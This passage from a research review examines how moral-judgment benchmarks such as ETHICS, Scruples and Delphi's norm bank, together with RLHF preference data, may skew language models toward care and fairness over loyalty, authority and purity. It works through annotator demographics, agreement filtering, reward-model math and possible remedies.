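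Purity is the hardest foundation to find. The MFQ-2's purity scale mainly measures sexual restraint, so removing highly sexual posts probably removed much of the relevant material. A model that ignored purity might lose very few points.

The reasons people give for their judgments fit this impression. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, annotators chose from ten moral principles to explain why acts in a sample of the commonsense items were wrong. Harm made up 41% of their choices and respectfulness 18%. But none of the ten principles covered purity or group loyalty, so an annotator who found an act degrading had to choose a different principle.

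### What the agreement rule removes

After workers wrote the scenarios, other workers relabelled them. Five people relabelled each item in the justice, deontology and short commonsense sets, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept the item if at least four agreed. For virtue ethics, all three relabellers had to agree on a trait. For utilitarianism, seven people ranked the scenarios, and only a majority had to confirm the writer's order.

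Suppose a short commonsense scenario describes someone opening a nightclub in a disused chapel, and 90% of devout people and 20% of secular people would call this wrong. The table shows how often the scenario would pass the four-of-five rule if the relabellers were drawn at random from different pools.

| Pool of relabellers | Share who call it wrong | Kept as "wrong" | Kept as "not wrong" | Kept in total |
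|---|---|---|---|---|
| All devout | 90% | 92% | Under 1% | 92% |
| Half devout | 55% | 26% | 13% | 39% |
| A quarter devout | 37.5% | 7% | 38% | 45% |
| All secular | 20% | Under 1% | 74% | 74% |

The rule removes most scenarios that divide the pool evenly. It is much worse at removing scenarios that divide the wider population when few people in the pool hold one of the views. An all-devout pool would usually keep the nightclub scenario and label it wrong, while an all-secular pool would usually keep it and label it not wrong. Either label would look uncontroversial.

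The third row may be the most realistic, although nobody recorded the religion or politics of the ETHICS relabellers. Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) note in *The Moral Integrity Corpus* that Mechanical Turk workers tend to be less religious than the general population. If a quarter of the pool were devout, the scenario would survive relabelling 45% of the time, and in about 85% of those cases it would have the secular majority's verdict.

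The utilitarianism part has a looser rule, so contested comparisons are more likely to stay in it than contested acts are to stay in the commonsense part. If 55% of people agree with the writer about which of two scenarios is more pleasant, the pair has about a 61% chance of staying in the dataset.

For the long Reddit posts, Hendrycks and colleagues required at least 100 votes, with 95% of them for the same verdict. Posts could pass with less agreement than that among readers, because the team counted votes on comments, and Reddit users can vote comments down as well as up. Suppose 175 readers think a poster was wrong and 75 disagree. If there is one comment for each view, and every reader votes for one and against the other, the comments score 100 and −100. The team counted negative totals as zero, so a 70% majority would appear unanimous. They say negative totals were rare, but downvotes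 could also shrink a minority's total without making it negative.

The team did not save the unfiltered data, so nobody can now check which scenarios the relabellers disagreed about, or whether those scenarios more often involved loyalty, authority and purity.

### The match with Indian annotators

Hendrycks and colleagues also had English-speaking workers in India relabel the short commonsense test items. Ten people judged each item, and their majority verdict matched the ETHICS label 93.9% of the time. They suggest that idioms and other misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches, which is plausible for workers reading another country's English. The true agreement between American and Indian majorities on these items could therefore be higher.

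But the items had already passed the four-of-five rule, and their writers had been trying to describe clear cases. The figure is evidence that Indian workers share most American verdicts about acts that Americans find easy to judge. It gives little idea of how often the two groups would agree about acts in general. The rule would still easily pass an act that nearly all Americans accept and most Indians condemn, so the match would have been lower if the writers had often described such acts.

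The majority vote also hides disagreement among the Indian workers. If each worker independently had a 74% chance of agreeing with each label, the majority of ten would still match about 94% of the labels. It would be more informative to report how often individual workers agreed, and to include some scenarios that had failed the American check.

### The case for uncontroversial scenarios

There is good reason to leave out hard cases. Clear ones are the best way to find basic problems, such as a model failing to label kicking a dog as wrong. A "wrong" answer about capital punishment might only mean that the model's output differed from the annotators' opinion. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that uncontroversial topics made it easier to collect unambiguous examples from a few English-speaking countries. They meant ETHICS to measure a model's existing knowledge of ethics, and considered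 it too small to teach that knowledge. They say it should not be used for dilemmas on which people substantially disagree, and they want future datasets to represent more communities.

They did address disagreement in part, by collecting about 1,000 additional Reddit posts on which 40% to 60% of the votes went to one side. In one, a man had accepted a promotion without considering his girlfriend's wish to move. They then tested whether a model's uncertainty could distinguish these posts from clear ones. The best of three models ranked a divided post as more uncertain than a clear one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models are old, and current ones may do much better, but the test is useful because a model should be able to detect when people disagree.

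The argument supports using ETHICS as a minimum standard, but not treating a high score as evidence that a model shares human values in general. Liberals and conservatives may both approve of a model that passes and still disagree with its judgments about flag burning or blasphemy.

### Wrong labels and weak questions

Even uncontroversial items can have bad labels. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, relabelled 100 randomly chosen items from each of the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics parts. They disagreed with 19% of the utilitarianism labels, though with a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 28%. They also judged that 17% of the utilitarianism items and 8% of the deontology items needed more context. Another 18% of the deontology items didn't test ethics, because anyone who knew what was physically possible could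 answer them.

Both relabellers trained as academic philosophers, and they suggest that their labels are more expert than the crowd workers'. Their training is relevant to judging whether an item tests ethics, but less relevant to judging which of two experiences is more pleasant, since Hendrycks and colleagues had asked workers to rank scenarios as a typical American would. Some of the 19% may therefore be differences in taste. But the utilitarianism items also had the loosest agreement rule, so many doubtful labels are unsurprising there.

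Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also object to how ETHICS divides up moral theories. Pleasantness matters to hedonists, who are only one kind of utilitarian. Rules matter to some utilitarians as well as to deontologists, and every plausible theory covers character. The theories differ in how they justify a rule or define a virtue, which the items don't test. This objection seems right, so a model's score on the "deontology" part shouldn't be read as a measure of how deontological the model is. The objection matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the model recognises a bad excuse.

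They suggest the MFQ-2 as a more promising starting point, because its makers tested it across cultures. Using it would at least bring in loyalty, authority and purity. But Jung and colleagues found that models' scores on the older MFQ did not match the values the models upheld when giving advice, so a benchmark would need to combine a questionnaire with judgments about specific cases.

### Giving the same answer for different reasons

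*Agreement Is Not Alignment* used ETHICS to compare the reasons that people and models give. It used a selection of 500 items, 100 from each part, because factual knowledge or surface wording was enough to answer many of the originals. This supports the complaint by Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin. Seven language models and three annotators from a Central European pool of five labelled each item.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of items. Their reasons differed most from the annotators' on the deontology items, which asked what was mainly wrong or right with an excuse. In one item, a driver refuses to pay at a toll booth because the car is stolen. All three annotators rejected the excuse, and two of them called it irrelevant to the duty to pay. All three models also rejected the excuse, but they called it morally wrong.

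The same difference appeared across the deontology items. People's most common choice was "irrelevant", at 38%, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. People also chose keeping promises more often than any other principle in these items (27%), and the models chose it much less often.

The human annotators also often disagreed about reasons. The table gives the average overlap between the sets of principles chosen by two annotators, by two of the leading models, and by an annotator and a model. An overlap of 1 means the two sets are identical.

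| Items | Two annotators | Two leading models | An annotator and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | .42 | .69 | .35 |
| Deontology | .27 | .48 | .24 |

On a typical item, a model's reasons differed from a person's only slightly more than two people's reasons differed from each other. The shift in the totals is better evidence of a real difference, because random disagreement between individuals would not push all the models in the same direction. But five annotators from one region are too few to show that people in general reason this way.

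On one justice item, all the annotators accepted a truck seller's claim to deserve good publicity, but the three leading models rejected it. The annotators may have seen publicity as a fair return for good service, while the models may have applied a stricter standard of formal entitlement. This is a disagreement about proportionality, on which people differ by ideology, but the study did not collect data on its annotators' politics.

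### Keeping the disagreement

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) drew on the same subreddit as the long ETHICS posts but kept the cases that divided people. It contains 32,766 anecdotes with 626,714 judgments of who was in the wrong. Commenters could blame the author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or say that they needed more information. The dataset gives the number of comments for each verdict rather than a single answer.

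These counts can be imprecise because half of the anecdotes have eight or fewer judgments. If a community is evenly split over whether to blame the author or the other person, eight randomly chosen commenters will divide 6–2 or more unevenly about 29% of the time.

Lourie and colleagues also changed how a model learns from divided judgments. An ordinary classifier might give "the author was wrong" a probability of .5 because it expects people to split evenly, or because it has no idea what they will say. Their model instead outputs a positive number *α*ⱼ for each verdict. The share of people it expects to choose verdict *j* is

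*α*ⱼ / Σₖ *α*ₖ

and the sum of the *α* values shows how sure it is. With two verdicts, values of 1 and 1 mean that any split is equally likely. Values of 50 and 50 mean that the model is about 95% sure that between 40% and 60% of people will choose each one. This would be useful for purity, where a model ought to distinguish a case that divides people from a case it doesn't understand.

The judgments come from anonymous Reddit users, so researchers can't tell whether religious and secular readers took different sides. Scruples also includes Dilemmas, a set of 10,000 pairs of acts in which crowd workers chose the less ethical act. Lourie and colleagues screened these workers partly by how well they agreed with one another. As with the MFRC's annotators, this could have excluded careful people with an unusual outlook.

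### Several rules for one reply

The Moral Integrity Corpus records the reasons for a moral judgment as well as disagreement about it. Ziems and colleagues collected about 38,000 chatbot replies to questions from Reddit. Three workers read each exchange, and each wrote a "rule of thumb" for judging the reply. They then noted whether the reply followed the rule, how serious breaking the rule would be, how many people worldwide would agree with it and which moral foundations it involved. The corpus adds liberty to the usual five foundations.

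In one example, the chatbot is asked whether it ever smokes marijuana illegally, and it replies that it does, to relax and to help its anxiety. The table shows four rules that apply.

| Rule | Foundation | Does the reply follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Using harmful substances is bad | Care | No |
| Trying recreational drugs is okay | Liberty | Yes |
| Breaking the law is wrong | Authority | No |
| People should be free to use any treatment that works | Care and liberty | Yes |

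In a dataset with one verdict per item, a majority would decide whether this reply was acceptable, and the verdict would not show that one objection was about health and another about the law. ETHICS would probably have excluded the item.

The 186 workers who annotated the corpus were all in the United States. About 25% leaned conservative, and they wrote 22% of the annotations. The workers also completed a short version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), and their answers showed the usual differences between liberals and conservatives. Ziems and colleagues point out that ETHICS and Scruples lack this kind of information about the people who judged their items.

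This is still a mostly liberal group, but it is far more useful than the 13 students known to have labelled the MFTC. If about 46 workers leaned conservative, comparing them with the other 140 would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in how readily they raise a concern. The workers also wrote their own rules, so the data show which concern first came to each person's mind. This would help test Haidt and Graham's claim that liberals often fail to notice binding concerns. A good test would compare how often liberal and conservative workers who saw the same replies wrote rules that appealed to loyalty, authority or purity.

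The foundation labels are less reliable. When people were tested on how well they could match the labels on these rules, their F1 scores were 57 for care, 48 for loyalty, 38 for authority, 35 for fairness and 31 for purity. Care is highest and purity lowest, as one might expect from the Twitter data, but fairness is below both loyalty and authority. Workers had to answer at least six of seven questions about the foundations and the rules correctly to take part, so the remaining disagreement is unlikely to come simply from not knowing the definitions.

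### Delphi and its norm bank

Delphi was the most prominent attempt to turn collected judgments into a working system. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained this language model to judge short descriptions of everyday acts, with answers such as "it's good" or "it's rude". Its public demonstration received more than four million queries.

They trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million examples from five existing datasets.

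| Source | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1,449,134 | 87% |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 9% |
| Scruples (Dilemmas) | 28,296 | 2% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | 2% |
| ETHICS (short commonsense scenarios) | 20,948 | 1% |

The total is much larger than the number of separate judgments people made. Social Chemistry 101 contains about 292,000 rules of thumb, which crowd workers wrote about situations from Reddit, short stories and an advice column. Jiang and colleagues turned them into over 1.4 million examples by rephrasing acts as questions, adding context and reversing some of the rules. Moral Stories also takes its norms from Social Chemistry 101, so about 95% of the norm bank depends on that dataset.

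Combining the sources also mixed different kinds of judgment. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) points out that Delphi called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", though doing so is unwise but hardly immoral. Delphi also answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon. Readers could take that answer as a description of the church's rule or as a condemnation of the person who breaks it, and devout and secular readers might understand it differently.

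Talat and colleagues make three more general criticisms, many of which they think also apply to ETHICS:

- **Whose judgments:** The people who labelled the source datasets were overwhelmingly white and in the United States, as far as their makers reported it.
- **Averaging:** Averaging many guesses can give a good estimate of an ox's weight, because the ox has a true weight. A majority's moral view can be badly wrong, as with widespread prejudice against Roma people in Europe.
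- **Description and prescription:** Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a description of people's morality. But a system that answers "it's wrong" is telling its user what not to do, and the user can't question the people behind the answer.

In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi describes moral common sense but does not prescribe it. They compare their method to one the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. They accept that this approach can reproduce shared prejudices. Rawls later argued that general principles of justice should correct such judgments, and Jiang and colleagues agree that a moral system should ideally combine people's judgments with such principles.

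A later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), concedes more to the critics. It states that the judgments come mainly from educated, white crowd workers in the United States, and that releasing them does not imply endorsing them. It still defends learning from examples, arguing that this leaves less room for researchers' own values than writing the rules would. It also cites research suggesting that different demographic groups have similar intuitions about philosophical cases. That research fits the finding that liberals and conservatives rank specific misdeeds in much the same order, but it is less reassuring about judgments of purity.

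The paper itself gives the example of Delphi calling it "normal" to eat with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, where people consider this unclean. The error concerns purity, and American crowd workers would have had little reason to mention the rule.

The 2025 paper also tested whether Delphi would affirm 38 human rights for 213 groups. It failed in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor and homeless people. The only political groups the paper lists as affected are Republicans and libertarians, and the only religious group is Protestants. The failures involve few prompts, and the test doesn't show that the crowd workers' politics caused them, but they would be worth checking in a system trained mostly on one group's judgments.

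The dispute over description would be easier to settle if Delphi's answers included their source. Someone could check a description like "Most of the American crowd workers we asked would call this wrong." Giving the share who disagreed, as Scruples does, would be better still. "It's wrong" omits both the source and the level of disagreement, and users will reasonably take it as a verdict.

Jiang and colleagues tested two ways of correcting Delphi. First, they collected new judgments on social justice and other topics where it had made mistakes, which reduced its failures on human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. Second, they combined its answers with ten moral principles, including rules against killing and breaking the law, and had a program find the most consistent verdict. Both corrections bring back some of the researchers' judgment, because someone has to decide which answers are mistakes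 and which principles to include.

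## Collecting preference data and seeing which moral concerns it rewards

Preference data change a model, unlike benchmarks such as ETHICS, which only test it. Raters say which of several answers is better, and training makes the model produce more answers like the ones they chose. In theory, this can turn a slight moral leaning among raters into a very strong one in the model. It is unclear how often this happens, because companies have published almost nothing about their raters' politics or religion, and because raters are only one of several influences on a model's answers.

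### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. Raters then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs (six pairs for four answers, 36 for nine). The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers with high scores.

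The reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

For each comparison, the penalty in training is −log of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. If a share *p* of raters prefer A, the average penalty is lowest when the formula gives exactly *p*, which happens when

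*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her brother keeps driving home drunk, and asks whether to report him. A care-based answer stresses the people he could hurt and advises her to call the police. Another answer stresses loyalty to family and advises her to confront him privately first. One group of raters prefers the care-based answer 80% of the time, and another group prefers it 30%.

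If three quarters of the raters come from the first group, the care-based answer wins .75 × .80 + .25 × .30 = 67.5% of comparisons, and its score is ln(.675/.325) = 0.73 higher than the other answer's. With equal numbers from each group, it wins 55% of comparisons and its score is 0.20 higher.

The scores don't show that there were two groups. A pool in which everyone is nearly indifferent and picks the care-based answer 55% of the time would produce the same gap of 0.20.

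### How training amplifies a small gap

If developers trained the language model on reward alone, it could drift into strange answers that happen to score well. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

average reward − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

Here *π* is the model in training, *π*₀ is the starting model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart their answers are. The weight *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If the model can give only answers A and B, the best solution is

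*π*(A) / *π*(B) = [*π*₀(A) / *π*₀(B)] × exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) / *β*)

Dividing the reward gap by a small *β* makes it much larger. The table shows the example when *β* is 0.1 and the starting model gives each answer half the time.

| Raters from the first group | Comparisons won by the care-based answer | Reward gap | Trained model gives the care-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67.5% | 0.73 | 99.9% |
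| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 45% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 73% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 25% | 42.5% | −0.30 | 5% |

Balancing the pool therefore doesn't produce a balanced model. The model would match the raters' 55 to 45 split only if *β* were 1. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. At that value, even the gap of 0.20 would lead the model to give the care-based answer more than 99.99% of the time.

Real training is less extreme than this. Developers usually stop before reaching the best solution, and the InstructGPT team also mixed in ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities. Still, *VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites evidence that training against a single reward model makes answers more uniform.

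The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave the care-based answer only 10% of the time, training on the even pool would raise the share to 45%, but the loyalty-based answer would still be slightly more common.

Answers also differ in ways unrelated to morality. If the care-based answer were vaguer, and this lowered its reward by 0.3 points, a model trained on the even pool's preferences would give that answer only 27% of the time. A small moral leaning among raters is therefore most likely to decide the outcome when the answers are otherwise about equally good.

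### What is known about the raters

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) compared their participants with those in five early surveys of people who gave feedback to AI companies. The table gives some of the figures.

| Project | People surveyed | Main countries | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | 21 | US 60% | 43% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 19 | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17% | 32% |
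| Anthropic, assistant | 28 | US 100% | 68% |
| Anthropic, attempts to provoke harmful answers | 115 | US 100% | 82% |
| DeepMind, Sparrow chatbot | 533 | UK 100% | 81% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | US 26%, UK 23% | 65% |

The comparison covers gender, age, sexual orientation, ethnicity and education, but not politics or religion. The two OpenAI surveys were voluntary and anonymous. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) published their survey because they thought groups affected by a model should be among those who rate it. There seems to be no published data on the politics or religion of the people who rate answers for today's leading models.

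The InstructGPT survey had no question about politics or moral views. About half of the roughly 40 contractors replied, and most of those were not American, so it would be a guess to say that liberal Americans shaped the model's moral outlook by choosing its answers. The Filipino and Bangladeshi raters may well have cared more about religion and authority than the students who labelled the Twitter and Reddit corpora.

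Ouyang and colleagues also selected raters partly for agreeing with the researchers about which answers were best and which texts were sensitive, a category that included political and judgmental texts. This carries the same risk as selecting the MFRC's annotators for agreement.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of raters made little difference overall. The team divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the group left out. But all the raters had passed the same screening, and the prompts were mostly ordinary customer requests. Testing the effect of moral outlook would require raters whose outlooks differ and prompts where those differences could affect their choices.

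For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about topics that divide people in their community. About 51% of participants were non-religious and 32% were Christian, while only 31 people were Muslim and five were Hindu. The basic demographic questions did not include politics.

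Participants described their religion in their own words, but the team sorted the answers by affiliation, not by how religious people were. Participants also wrote short descriptions of their core beliefs, which could help researchers identify people for whom religion is central.

The Community Alignment dataset records the political orientation of raters in each country, including Brazil, France and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). It also includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by politics. Researchers who have each rater's orientation can adjust for politics themselves.

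### Training on liberal and conservative ratings separately

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on raters' ideology. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, scoring them on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness.

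Conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals on two of the five scales. Their odds of giving a higher rating were 27% higher for emotional awareness and 28% higher for sensitivity. (The paper's abstract gives 28% for emotional awareness.) These differences are modest, since if liberals agreed half the time that an answer was emotionally aware, conservatives would agree about 56% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly on toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness.

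Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven small models on equal numbers of ratings from liberals and conservatives. They used direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored 0.049 higher on that quality (*p* = .010), or about five percentage points, than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The toxicity of their answers did not differ significantly.

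Training depends on how differently a rater scores two answers, so a model learns very little from someone who gives every answer a high rating. Liberals may have drawn sharper distinctions, which would explain why the more generous raters produced the less emotionally aware models.

The scoring method could also explain the result. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers, and if its standard for emotional awareness was closer to the liberals', it would have given higher scores to the models trained on their ratings. Two human experts agreed with its judgments 85% of the time, but they checked only 50 answers, and their politics are unknown.

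The experiment shows that separating raters by ideology can measurably change a model, but not whether the change involves care, loyalty or any other moral foundation. Gender was the only topic, and the team did not collect moral profiles or religiosity. A similar experiment with answers that appeal to different foundations would test the worked example much more directly.

### Auditing the data for moral concerns

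Researchers can also look for moral concerns in existing preference data. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled 6,501 examples from a public Anthropic dataset by the main value each expressed. They then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the full dataset and two others.

Two thirds of the labelled examples were about seeking information or knowledge. Another 6% were about empathy and helpfulness, and 3% were about justice and rights. The seven main categories don't include loyalty, authority or purity. The audit covers part of authority because it counts obeying the law under duty, but it can't show how often raters rewarded respect for a parent or a sacred place.

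The audit is also weak evidence of what raters preferred. In the Anthropic data, the classifier assigned justice and rights to 1.76% of both the chosen and the rejected conversations, and knowledge to 33.84% of the chosen and 33.71% of the rejected. These percentages reflect what people talked to the chatbot about, which is the same whichever answer the rater chose.

The classifier may often have missed the difference between the two answers because it processed at most 128 tokens, or about 100 words, of each example. The chosen and rejected conversations in this dataset are normally identical until the final reply, so in a long conversation the classifier would have stopped before the part that differed.

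A better audit would predict each choice from the difference between the two answers:

logit P(A chosen) = Σ *w*ₖ (*f*ₖ(A) − *f*ₖ(B)) + controls

Here *f*ₖ(A) is how strongly answer A appeals to foundation *k*, and *w*ₖ is how much raters reward that appeal. The controls would include length, accuracy and whether the answer did what the user asked. The weights are on the same scale as the reward gaps above, so a weight of 0.2 could have a large effect after training. If the data recorded raters' ideology and religiosity, researchers could also check whether the weights differ between groups.

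This audit would need reliable labels for the answers. Classifiers do poorly on purity, and errors in measuring *f*ₖ would usually push the estimated weight towards zero, so an apparent lack of reward for purity could be due to classifier errors. Human labels for a few thousand pairs chosen for their moral content would probably be more useful than automatic labels for a whole dataset.

### Comparing models before and after

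Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues published an early comparison of models with and without training on human feedback in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers with the answers of various groups of Americans. The resulting score is 1 for a perfect match.

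| Model | Training | Match with conservatives | Match with liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande (AI21 Labs) | Internet text | .800 | .786 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21 Labs) | Human feedback added | .780 | .788 |
| davinci (OpenAI) | Internet text | .773 | .774 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Human feedback added | .683 | .721 |

For both companies, the later model matched liberals better than conservatives, while the earlier one matched both about equally or conservatives slightly better. OpenAI's later model also matched both groups less well than its predecessor, partly because it gave nearly all its probability to one answer. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%, higher than in almost any group of people, which is the kind of amplification the reward formula predicts.

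This comparison is only suggestive evidence about human feedback, because the models within each pair may have differed in other ways. "Human feedback" also includes examples that people wrote, as well as preference comparisons. The lean varied by topic too. Santurkar and colleagues found that even the generally liberal OpenAI models expressed conservative views on religion, so a model's average political lean would be a poor guide to its views on purity. All these models are now very old.

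### The moral foundations of finished models

More recent studies measure moral foundations directly. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to judge 116 short scenes, each showing a violation of one foundation or of a social norm. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than a sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models.

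Within most companies, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were generally closer to it than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The differences between companies may come from their different training choices, but Kirgis could not tell which stage of training was responsible.

The pattern looks like a liberal moral profile, but the loyalty result may have another explanation. Loyalty often conflicts with honesty, and developers train models to be honest. A model could therefore be lenient about an employee who jokes with competitors about the company's bad year without caring less about groups in general. American views may also have changed since the human ratings were published in 2015.

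It is also unclear what such ratings measure in a model. Besides the mismatch between models' MFQ scores and their advice, Jung and colleagues found that many models changed their answers when the order of the options was reversed, which should make little difference to a person. In the worst cases, on questionnaires about sexism and racism, fewer than 30% of a model's answers stayed the same. Rewording the questions changed answers much less, and most models were about as consistent as people.

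Kirgis improved on the MFQ's abstract statements by using concrete scenes. But the models still chose a number from a fixed scale, which few users ask them to do. Someone who wants to know what training rewarded would learn more by asking a model to advise the woman with the drunk-driving brother, preferably with the request worded in several ways.

A prompt can also change a model's apparent outlook. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) told 12 models to endorse or reject particular moral values and then gave them the Political Compass Test, which scores economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian to authoritarian, each from −10 to 10. The table shows the average difference in the models' scores between endorsing and rejecting each foundation.

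| Foundation | Economic scale (positive = right) | Social scale (positive = authoritarian) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 |
| Loyalty | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Authority | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| Purity | 0.6 | 4.8 |

These shifts are large, although comparing endorsement with rejection makes them look larger than comparing either with the model's ordinary answers would. Some of the shift is also to be expected, because the test asks about religion and personal morality, and a model told to value purity would be inconsistent if its answers to those questions didn't change. Still, a company could change a chatbot's answers by adding a few sentences about loyalty or authority to its instructions, without collecting any new ratings.

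### Raters and the other influences

If a finished model favours care over loyalty, the cause may be the text it first learned from, which shapes its leanings before raters are involved. According to Jung and colleagues, Pellert and colleagues found that older text models such as BERT, which had no preference training, tended to stress moral norms associated with conservatives. Along with the AI21 figures above, this suggests that internet text alone doesn't always produce a liberal lean. The evidence is weak, though, because the BERT result also comes from questionnaires.

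Written instructions can matter as much as the raters' own views. In guidance for evaluating its finished models, OpenAI told raters that a harmless answer should treat people with "kindness, respect and consideration" and should not denigrate particular groups, promote illegal activity, or include sexual content that nobody had asked for. Most of this guidance concerns care and fairness. A little of it concerns authority and perhaps purity, and the published excerpt doesn't mention loyalty. A devout conservative who followed it carefully could make much the same choices as a secular liberal.

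The instructions for collecting the training data instead put helpfulness to the user first. In the earlier example of a letter to the council about a chapel turned into a nightclub, raters following that rule would favour the answer that drafts the letter, whatever they think of nightclubs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model reflected the researchers' preferences as well as the raters', because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases.

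Raters can also choose only from the answers they see. Ali and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues compared 21 leading models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied much less than the people's. If all the answers to the question about the drunk-driving brother stress public safety, raters can't reward loyalty, even if they value it above everything else.

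Companies can avoid much of the disagreement between raters by writing principles themselves. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers according to a written list of principles, and its choices serve as preference data. Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles can impose a narrow set of values. The objection is fair, but outsiders can read and criticise published principles much more easily than the unwritten preferences of 40 contractors.

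Constitutional AI originally relied on a model to compare responses for harmlessness and on people to compare them for helpfulness. Human raters had therefore already lost much of their direct role in judging harmlessness, where moral outlook probably matters most. There don't seem to be public figures on how much of this judging models now do at Anthropic or other companies.

Human raters may still influence the next model indirectly, because the model that gives the feedback learned partly from earlier human feedback. If that model is lenient about disloyalty, as the models in the study by Kirgis were, it might prefer lenient answers, and the next model could learn the same leniency without new human ratings. Recruiting more conservative raters would do little to change this unless their ratings affected the model that gives the feedback.

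### Remedies and their costs

The worked example can also show the effects of different remedies. The table assumes equal numbers of people from the two groups and a *β* of 0.1 wherever there is a reward.

| Remedy | How often the model gives the care-based answer |
|---|---|
| One reward model for a balanced pool | 88% |
| A reward model for each group, with the scores averaged | 94% |
| A separate chatbot for each group | Over 99.99% for the first group, 0.02% for the second |
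| Matching the distribution of people's preferences | 55% |

A politically balanced pool of raters is the simplest remedy, but it is difficult to recruit. Ali and colleagues aimed for balance across the political spectrum and still ended up with 54% liberals and 19% conservatives. Weighting can correct this, but each conservative's ratings would have to count 2.8 times as much as each liberal's, which would reduce precision as much as losing about 23% of the people in the two groups. Companies that hire their own raters may also face legal limits. Ouyang and colleagues say they could not hire contractors on demographic criteria for legal reasons, so they asked applicants which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to recognise.

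**Separate reward models** preserve the difference between groups, but developers still have to combine the scores. Averaging them gives more weight to the group with stronger preferences, which is why the care-based answer becomes more common in the table. Developers could instead try to protect whichever group is worse off, but they would first need to decide what counts as an equally good result for each group, because the Bradley–Terry formula determines only the differences between answers' scores. Dividing the data also leaves less for each reward model, which is a serious problem for small religious groups.

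Giving each group a separate chatbot avoids combining the scores. But the one in five people in the first group who preferred the loyalty-based answer would almost never see it. A company would also have to ask users about their politics or religion, or guess them. Santurkar and colleagues warn that models that adapt to users' views could increase polarisation and create echo chambers.

**Personalisation** adapts a model to an individual, without assuming that all conservatives or all Muslims want the same thing. This fits the evidence that people's individual habits predict their labels better than their demographic group does. It requires enough ratings from each person. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, brought back 530 of the original 1,500 PRISM participants. The share aged 55 to 64 rose from 13% to 18%, so the mix of participants can change even in a study designed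 around individuals.

**Matching a distribution** makes a model's answers as varied as people's. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains models on measured distributions of human values. It criticises an alternative that simulates groups with separate models, because it is hard to check whether each model represents its group. But training on measured distributions requires survey data, which don't exist for most questions people ask a chatbot. It also works better for describing opinion than for giving advice. The woman asking about her brother would get one answer or the other by chance, when it might be more useful to explain both considerations and let her decide.

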